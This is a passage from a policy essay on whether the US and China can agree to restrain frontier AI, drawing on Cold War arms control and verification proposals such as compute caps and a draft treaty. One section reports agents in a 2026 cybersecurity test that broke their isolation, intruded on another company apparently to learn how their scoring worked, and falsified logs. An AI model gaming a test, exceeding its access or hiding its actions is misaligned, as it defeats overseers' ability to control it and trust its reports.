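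A government can also judge a rival too generously. Jervis describes how British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as if his grievances were limited and a fair settlement would satisfy him. He attributes this partly to their beliefs about what had caused the First World War. A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game will offer reassurance to a rival that intends to exploit it.

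An agreement that no higher authority enforces can hold only if each side is better off restraining itself once the consequences of being caught are included. Neither side needs to prefer restraint without those consequences, as the repeated game shows, but it helps a great deal if they do, because the agreement can then survive slower detection and weaker punishment. Washington does not appear to meet even the first, easier requirement at present. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title, and Trump still rejects global regulation of AI. Beijing's position is harder to read because it advocates cooperation while in second place, where it would give up less under a joint limit. A better test would be whether China would still want a limit if it could buy all the chips it needed.

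## Getting rival governments to accept the same account of the danger

How much a government expects to gain from restraint depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. In the simplest example in the previous section, a government preferred joint restraint to racing alone once it put the chance of losing control of its AI above 25 percent. If Washington puts that chance at 30 percent and Beijing puts it at 5 percent, only Washington wants an agreement. If both put it at 30 percent but neither knows the other's estimate, they may still race.

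### Four meanings of recognition

A claim that the United States and China both recognise the dangers of AI can mean four different things:

1. Each government privately believes that the present course of AI development is dangerous.
2. Each says so in public.
3. Each knows that the other believes it.
4. Each accepts that its own programme, and not only its rival's, is part of the failure.

A government's public statements about the dangers of AI can differ from what it believes. It can warn of dangers it does not believe in to slow a rival or please voters, or keep quiet about its concerns to avoid alarming investors.

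Private belief in the danger on both sides is not enough for an agreement. In the assurance game, a government without safeguards holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose both governments are alarmed, and Washington thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Beijing is. Washington also thinks there is a 75 percent chance that an alarmed Beijing would be confident enough about Washington to hold back. It therefore puts the chance that Beijing will hold back at 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent, and races. If Beijing reasons the same way, it races too, although both governments see the danger and each thinks the other probably sees it. If Washington had been 90 percent sure that Beijing was alarmed, its estimate would have been 67.5 percent, just enough for restraint. A joint statement that both leaders make in each other's presence can therefore achieve more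 than two separate intelligence briefings with the same content.

A government will find it hardest to accept its own part in the failure. If it admits that its AI programme is not under control, it also admits that it failed to supervise it. Opponents at home will ask why it let companies build such systems, and the companies' investors will object. Abroad, the admission weakens its bargaining position, because a rival that knows how badly the government wants a deal can ask for more.

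The rival may also suspect a trick. If the leading country announces that AI has become too dangerous for anyone to build, the country in second place may conclude that the leader wants to freeze the race while it is ahead. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), a 12 November editorial in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. A Chinese official might also remember that Amodei, who called for a slower pace in September 2026, had proposed two years earlier that democracies use AI to gain military superiority. A warning from the country in second place raises the suspicion that it wants a pause so that it can catch up.

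A government that sees danger only in its rival's AI has no reason to restrain its own. AsiaOne reported that in November Bessent argued American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers. Chinese models may well be dangerous, but this argument leads to faster American development.

### Cuba and the hotline

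The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case of shared fear producing an agreement between enemies. On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Five days later a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over the island and killed its pilot. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

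During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had trouble exchanging messages. Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev, and a harsher one arrived before Kennedy had replied. The Soviet ambassador later recalled that he gave his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. Khrushchev had his final decision read out on Radio Moscow because that was faster than diplomatic channels.

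On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in Geneva that set up a direct line for emergencies. The line carried written messages by teleprinter, though many people imagine a red telephone. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a reserve. Each government had to keep its own end working at all times and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The line opened on 30 August.

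The hotline left both countries free to build whatever weapons they liked, and neither had to accept blame for the crisis. It proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were going to attack Egypt.

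Kennedy came close to admitting his own country's part in the danger. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, he asked Americans to examine their attitudes towards the Soviet Union and described a cycle in which new weapons on one side led to new weapons on the other. He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press printed the speech, and the partial test ban followed that summer. It helped that Kennedy had come out of the Cuban missile crisis looking like the winner, that his country had many more missiles than the Soviet Union, and that he backed his words with a concession on testing.

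But the crisis also intensified the arms race, because the fright that persuaded Soviet leaders to talk to Washington also persuaded them to build more missiles. A Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. The crisis made the idea of a hotline urgent, but American disarmament proposals had already suggested faster communications.

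### Covid-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

The Covid-19 pandemic killed far more people than the Cuban missile crisis, but it did much less for cooperation between the United States and China than the missile crisis did for cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, cites an official count of more than 7 million deaths and estimates of 19.2 million to 36.3 million total excess deaths.

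Both governments soon knew that the virus was dangerous, and each knew that the other knew, but they could not agree on who was at fault. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". China gave outside investigators only limited access to early data, so the virus's origin remained unresolved and each side could keep its own explanation.

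Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They missed their deadline of May 2024 and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the WHO had declared COVID-19 an emergency. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Under it, states should strengthen disease surveillance and health systems, and participating drug makers would reserve a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests for the WHO to distribute, at least half of that as donations. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or change national laws.

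The negotiators left the hardest question to a separate annex, which would set out how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they would get in return. The agreement could open for signature only after member states adopted the annex, and it then needed 60 ratifications to take effect. China supported the agreement. The United States had left the talks in January 2025, when Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO.

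The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of recognition. The hotline required two leaders to agree on some cable and teleprinters, whereas the pandemic had more than 190 countries bargaining over vaccines, patents and money. But the pandemic does show that a disaster that hurts everyone does not always bring governments together. After an AI disaster, governments may also disagree about where it started, as they did after the outbreak in Wuhan, whereas in October 1962 both leaders knew who had put the missiles in Cuba.

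### Does progress need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on AI governance may become possible only when inaction hurts governments and companies too much to ignore. They see little chance of an enforceable agreement before then. The United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. A crisis could break this deadlock because it forces leaders to decide quickly and weakens those who would normally block a decision.

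They do not recommend waiting for a crisis, pointing out that crises often produce new rules but not reliably good ones. In their account, the outcome depends on whether leaders treat the event as a shared crisis, whether someone has accepted authority to respond, whether institutions exist that can carry out decisions, and whether the main players' interests align.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 scores well on all four. Every major economy suffered at the same time, economists understood how the trouble spread from bank to bank, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to act. The response strengthened the G20, a forum of major economies, and produced the Financial Stability Board and stricter international standards for bank capital. In May 2017, the malicious program WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's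 health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but the attack led to little international governance, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

They therefore want governments and companies to do most of the work in advance:

- draft treaties that states can adopt quickly, including agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks;
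- public AI safety institutes with money, legal powers in a crisis and defined conditions for using them;
- technical tools for shutting down or repairing a model that is causing harm;
- private channels between governments and between experts;
- better arrangements for companies to tell governments what their models can do and how they have failed;
- plans for explaining a crisis to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.

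The response to the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, which the paper also cites, shows that preparation can help states reach an agreement quickly, but the agreement may still be narrow. The accident happened on 26 April, and by 26 September member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. They could move this fast partly because the agency already existed. But the notification convention only requires a state to report an accident that could spread radiation across borders. It does not limit reactors, and states may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

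Even after the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government admitted only part of its failure. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, its scientists gave a detailed account that impressed foreign experts but blamed mainly the operators. In 1992 an IAEA advisory group, which had more information, put much more weight on faults in the reactor's design. The operators' mistakes were easier for the government to admit because the Soviet Union had other reactors of the same design in service.

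The argument that a crisis can lead rivals to agree is therefore strongest for rules on notification and mutual help, and the evidence is weak for a limit on frontier AI. The paper's main cases were chosen to compare different kinds of response, and it does not count the crises that led to no rules. It also does not show that an AI crisis would share the features that made 2008 manageable.

A crisis could just as easily make rival governments blame each other more. WannaCry spread in May 2017, but the US government did not publicly blame North Korea until December. If an AI agent shut down a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have only hours to decide whether it was an accident, the work of criminals or an American attack. An American denial would not settle the question, because an attacker would also say it was an accident.

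The harm might also fall mainly on one side. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of a system and the damage stays inside China. Beijing might want a pause, while Washington might conclude that Chinese developers are reckless and that American ones should stay ahead. Both governments will draw the same lesson only if the accident looks as though it could have happened in either country.

### The warnings of 2026

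Both governments could learn from an American accident in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human help. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

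OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, Axios reported.

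OpenAI needed a week to trace the attack to its own agents, and the target was another American company. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. All three organisations that published reports are American, and one of them ran the test. If a similar incident hit a Chinese power grid, Beijing would be unlikely to accept their findings as they stood.

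The incident did spread alarm beyond the industry. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September. An international scientific panel on AI, citing the break-in, warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so he has reason to stress such statements.

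People who build AI also addressed the speed of frontier development, in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and in Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei wrote that AI systems were starting to improve AI systems across the industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him about pacing, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. According to Axios, Trump responded that AI needed only one guardrail, a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

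According to VOA, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

When the heads of competing companies say their own technology needs restraint, they are at least partly admitting their role in the danger. That makes their warnings more credible than the same words from campaigners, but it does not commit any government. Company heads also have other motives, since rules that apply to everyone would protect the leading firms from rivals willing to take more risks. Every company head named here is American, so a sceptical reader in Beijing can treat the debate as the leaders discussing how to stay ahead.

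### What the two governments have said

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The September summit produced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

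*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are almost the same. In both, the two governments agree to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and to open a channel for incidents. But the White House text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and adds that the leaders agreed to use the term, while the Chinese text uses "artificial intelligence". This difference is harmless if everyone knows the terms mean the same thing. The larger weakness is that neither text names a particular risk or describes the present course of development as a failure.

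Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, reports that they held a first round in the United States in September and scheduled the next for 27 November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. In early December it was still unclear whether the November round had taken place, and with what result.

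In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi went further in public than the September text had. He called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted regulations. Yet at the same summit, Trump rejected global regulation in front of the other leaders and called superintelligence "almost completely good", according to VOA.

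A listener in Beijing can't easily tell which of these statements reflects American policy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in The Straits Times that Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident the United States is ahead. If so, his willingness to talk is poor evidence that he is alarmed about the danger, and he could lose that willingness if China caught up.

### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

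The agreement to set up an incident channel is the closest the two governments have come to repeating the 1963 hotline, but the channel does not appear to be operating yet. On 10 November, Bessent still spoke of it as something the two countries were establishing. Neither government had announced that it was in service by early December, when about as much time had passed since the September summit as the hotline took to open after the agreement for it was signed.

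The equipment for an AI hotline is easy to set up, but a government may know less about an incident than its companies do. In 1963, a leader who wanted to send a message already knew what had happened and needed only a line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, he said, and would probably have to assign technical staff to the work. He thinks the hotline could remain useful in periods of tension if both sides can protect the sensitive information they send through it.

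Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Experts who spoke to VOA gave different answers. Triolo would start with agents that gain unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country, while Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The governments might exchange messages every week under Triolo's threshold, but perhaps once a year under Chan's.

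The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute with ties to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that China and the United States agree on shared terms for AI risks. This is feasible even with little trust, because agreeing on definitions reveals no secrets and restricts no one's development. It would also help keep the two governments from signing a promise that each understands differently. For example, American officials might take "loss of control" to mean a model that evades its operators, while Chinese officials might also include a model that produces politically forbidden content. But two governments can define a danger in the same words and still disagree about how likely it is or whose systems cause it.

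A working channel also fails if one side does not answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined. Military contacts have improved since. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But work on a memorandum to prevent military accidents has gone slowly, partly because American officials disagree with one another.

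### An unwritten understanding about military decisions

According to VOA, Bessent announced the day after the Shenzhen meeting that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but no written statement released after the talks includes that agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

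Even Bessent's description left the scope open. He spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which are very different promises. An army makes thousands of small decisions a day, including which drone image to examine first, and already leaves some of them to software. The Czech article raises the question of whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

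In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower than the 2026 understanding but clearer, and both governments included it in their published accounts. The 2026 understanding may still be worth having, because both governments have reason to fear a war started by a machine and neither has to admit that its own AI programme has failed. For the same reason, it gives little indication of whether they would restrain those programmes.

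### Why neither government accepts a slowdown

Trump does not share the fear that humanity could lose control of AI and argues that no one can hold back its development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report of 4 December. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to keep the United States ahead. His administration has asked for some precautions at home through a voluntary accord with leading companies, but at the UN in September he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

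Beijing has also rejected a slowdown, though it speaks more warmly of international governance. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September that China wants the UN to be the main channel for global rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's commerce ministry says that American limits on advanced chips and on remote access to computing power abroad are meant to suppress Chinese AI, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. A government that believes its rival is already trying to slow it down will probably see a proposal for a joint slowdown as another attempt to do so. The newest of these limits came out on 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump discussed AI safety in Shenzhen.

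These positions leave some room for talks. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would apply to both countries' companies without requiring either country to stop development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. VOA reports that he told a panel the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China trails the United States by little enough to believe it can catch up.

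Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as the setting for that meeting. But AI will compete with trade for the leaders' attention. Their tariff truce expires in January. On 30 November the Trump administration warned American companies of growing risks in China, and Beijing called the warning "smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

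### How to tell whether recognition is real

Two governments could agree on the same limit on AI while fearing different dangers, if the limit reduced both. Washington might fear that an AI system will escape its developers' control, and Beijing might fear that criminals or foreign agents will use one against the state. They also do not need a complete shared account of the danger. Governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer before scientists had fully explained the damage.

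How much of the danger each government must recognise depends on what the agreement would require it to do. The hotline required only that both leaders fear an accidental war and know that the other feared it too. An AI incident channel requires about as much. A limit on frontier AI would restrict each country's own companies, and a government that thinks its own programme is safe would have little reason to accept it except to restrain its rival. A deal on that basis is possible, but it would last only as long as the rival's restraint seemed worth the restrictions at home. It is therefore very helpful for each government to accept its own part in the failure, though the historical cases do not show that this is necessary.

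By this standard, the evidence from 2026 amounts to public statements of concern and some shared knowledge that both governments worry about accidents and about machines that start wars. Neither has publicly accepted that its own frontier programme is inadequately controlled. More summits with friendly statements would not change this assessment. The following signs would:

- Both governments publish the same description of a specific danger, and it covers systems that their own companies build. "Risks and benefits" would not count, because no one could disagree with it.
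- One government reports an accident in its own country before the other has discovered it. This would be the strongest sign, because the embarrassment would make the report a costly signal.
- Each government names the people who run its end of the incident channel, and they exchange regular test messages. The channel keeps working through a quarrel over chips or Taiwan.
- A government delays a valuable model or military system of its own for safety reasons, at a visible cost, without demanding anything in return.
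- Officials who want to win the race start using the shared description of the danger when they argue with their own colleagues. Words meant only for the rival tend to disappear from debates about budgets and military plans.

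## Choosing a limit that can be observed

Two governments that fear the same danger still have to decide what to limit. They worry about what AI systems can do, but satellites cannot photograph capabilities, so the governments would have to limit a proxy, such as the size of a training run or the number of chips in a country. The choice of proxy largely determines how each government can check the other's compliance. Negotiators who agree on a limit before considering how to verify it may find no method that both sides would accept.

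### Which technologies governments have managed to limit

Almost every weapon is related to a civilian technology. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons, to find out why governments could limit some and not others. They scored each technology on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

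If an outsider cannot tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Ships were widespread, but guns and armour made warships easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did without inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks the same as one that enriches it for bombs, but nuclear sites are few and separate from the rest of the economy, and many governments have let inspectors in.

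Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. Anti-satellite weapons fell into it in the 1970s, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. American officials struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless, and they feared that inspections would reveal too much about their other satellites. These talks and two later rounds failed. But in June 1979 the two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles, which were easy to recognise. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone is the 1972 convention against biological weapons. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years after joining.

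They expect AI to land in the dead zone too, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread. They suggest that governments might do better to restrict how others use AI than what AI others possess, although governments could then respond only after the damage. But this forecast is about agreements that restrict military AI and leave civilian AI alone. A limit on frontier AI could cover both, and inspectors would then need to know only whether anyone is training a model above the limit, not what the model is for.

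The difficulty depends on which part of AI is being limited. A finished model fails both tests, since it is a file that anyone can copy and that a company may sell to hospitals and armies alike. AI chips do better, because their large stacks of fast memory distinguish them from the chips in phones. But an inspector who looked closely enough to tell training from inference might see a bank's data or a developer's trade secrets. A data centre's use is about as hard to judge from outside as an enrichment plant's, and far more unrelated business goes on inside it.

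### The test ban of 1963

American, British and Soviet negotiators spent almost five years trying to ban all nuclear tests. Talks opened in Geneva in October 1958, and the three countries stopped testing until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Distant instruments could detect an explosion in the air from its pressure wave and radioactive debris. An underground explosion shook the earth much as a small earthquake did, and seismometers of the time could not reliably tell the two apart from a distance. The United States therefore wanted the right to send teams to the site of a suspicious tremor.

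The argument narrowed to the number of inspection visits a year. The Americans first asked for about 20, then eight to ten, then seven. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three, believing from earlier conversations that the Americans would accept that, and he felt cheated when Kennedy refused. He also suspected that the inspectors would be spies, while critics in the US Senate thought even seven visits too few. The two sides had not agreed on who would be on the teams or how large an area the teams could search, so a compromise on the number might not have been enough.

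The United States and Britain had offered a nuclear test ban that exempted underground tests in 1962, and Khrushchev took up the idea on 2 July 1963. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text ten days later. The treaty allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond the testing country's borders. It required no inspections, because each side could watch for violations with its own aircraft, ground stations and satellites.

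The parties kept to the treaty, apart from some debris that leaked from underground tests, and fallout declined. But both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, almost all of them underground. France and China did not sign, and continued testing in the air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty therefore did much more for public health than for arms control. A full ban with a few inspections might have achieved more, or each side might have accused the other of cheating after every tremor. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but it took effect only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on how to measure the size of the explosions.

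### SALT I and the warheads it left out

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ballistic missile freeze. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked for inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos and flew its space rockets from large, well-known launch sites. Satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise.

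The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty restricting defences against missiles and a five-year agreement that froze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union had about 1,600. Each government would check the other by "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other ways of watching a country from outside its territory. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide things from it.

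But limiting launchers did not limit the warheads that each side feared. Engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. From above, a silo with three warheads looks the same as a silo with one. In 1970 the Americans had proposed a ban on testing and deploying such missiles, with inspections. The Soviet side, which had not yet tested one, wanted to ban production and deployment but allow tests, and it refused inspections. Each proposal suited the country that made it, because the United States had already done much of its testing and nobody could have checked a production ban from outside. The Americans began deploying multiple warheads in June 1970, and the 1972 agreement allowed them to continue.

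Competition moved to warheads. By common estimates, the two countries together had about 8,000 strategic warheads in 1972 and roughly twice as many ten years later. The agreement let each side add warheads while complying in full, though it did not cause the increase, since both programmes were under way before anyone signed.

The SALT II treaty of 1979 included a counting rule because outsiders could see missile tests but not how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. If a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted as carrying them. The treaty never entered into force, but the rule is a useful model for AI. Two governments could treat any building with thousands of AI chips and very fast links between them as a training site, whatever its owner says it is for.

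### Seven things an AI agreement could limit

Proposals for AI range from exchanging accident reports to banning research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the measures a halt would need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and examines the facility size at which the checks stop working. The eight include *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. Another of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California.

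| What the parties limit | What an outsider can see | What escapes | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence about accidents (incident notices) | Accidents that cross a border or become public | Accidents inside a company or a secret programme | Washington and Beijing, in their September 2026 plan for a channel |
| Certain uses, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | Sometimes the act, after the damage | Software inside a command system | Biden and Xi, for nuclear weapons, in 2024 |
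| Forbidden capabilities (red lines), such as self-improvement | Test results, if the developer allows tests | Models that nobody tests, or that hide what they can do | Miotti and colleagues |
| Development after a system reaches an agreed level (a slowdown trigger) | Test results, as for red lines | Developers who avoid running the decisive test | Barnett and colleagues, as one possible measure |
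| Compute per training run | Large data centres, from their cooling and power use | Small or scattered sites, better algorithms, heavier use of compute at inference | Scher and colleagues (10^24 FLOP), Al Ramiah and colleagues (10^25), Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre (10^27) |
| Chip production or stocks | Chip factories, sales records | Chips already sold, smuggling | Barnett and colleagues (a production moratorium) |
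| Kinds of research | Publications, hiring, large experiments | Small experiments and unpublished ideas | Scher and colleagues |

Incident notices are hard to check, but a government that stays silent about an accident usually gains little, so the two sides can tolerate some cheating. Cheating on a ban on certain uses of AI is harder to tolerate, because a general who lets software choose targets may gain minutes in a war, and the other side would find out too late to respond.

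Red lines and slowdown triggers come closest to addressing what governments fear. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before developers train it, so by the time a test shows that it has crossed the line, the model already exists and someone can copy it. Slowdown triggers also give developers a reason not to test thoroughly, because a developer that reports reaching the specified capability level has to stop.

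A compute cap applies before the model exists, and large training runs need large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a facility's computing power by the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too big for the building. At 1,000, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and hotels. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They conclude that satellites can mostly find sites of 10,000 or more if nobody is trying to hide them. If a state does try, they cannot rule out that it could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Their figure of 10,000 rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

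Chips are easier to follow from the factory than to find later. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further tracing would still leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. A moratorium on production avoids the search, because a rival can see whether a chip factory is running. Barnett and colleagues suggest a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research. That seems optimistic, since developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models on fewer chips. Barnett and colleagues also mention chips designed to run models but not to train them efficiently.

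Research is the hardest to observe. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster that small. A government would have a better chance of monitoring the researchers, because only some thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and large experiments, which are needed because many ideas that work in small trials fail at scale. Scher lists 28 ways to check on a ban, including whistleblower rewards, interviews and undercover operations. He guesses that a ban would reduce effort on such research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Most of that reduction would come from people who obey the law, so the estimate does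 not apply to a secret state programme, which is what a distrustful rival worries about.

### The MIRI draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 limits training, chips and research to prevent artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could observe that capability in time, so the parties would presume that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. SALT II's counting rule relied on a similar presumption.

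The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Members could own AI chips under supervision, while non-members could not buy the chips or the machines that make them. Taiwan, which manufactures most of the chips, would accept inspections under a special arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models could use at most 10^23 FLOP. The parties could allow exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars.

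Developers have already trained models above the main limit. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24. These models could stay in use, so a country with better models on the day of signing would keep that advantage for a while. Scher and colleagues accept, however, that the United States would lose its technological lead under the treaty.

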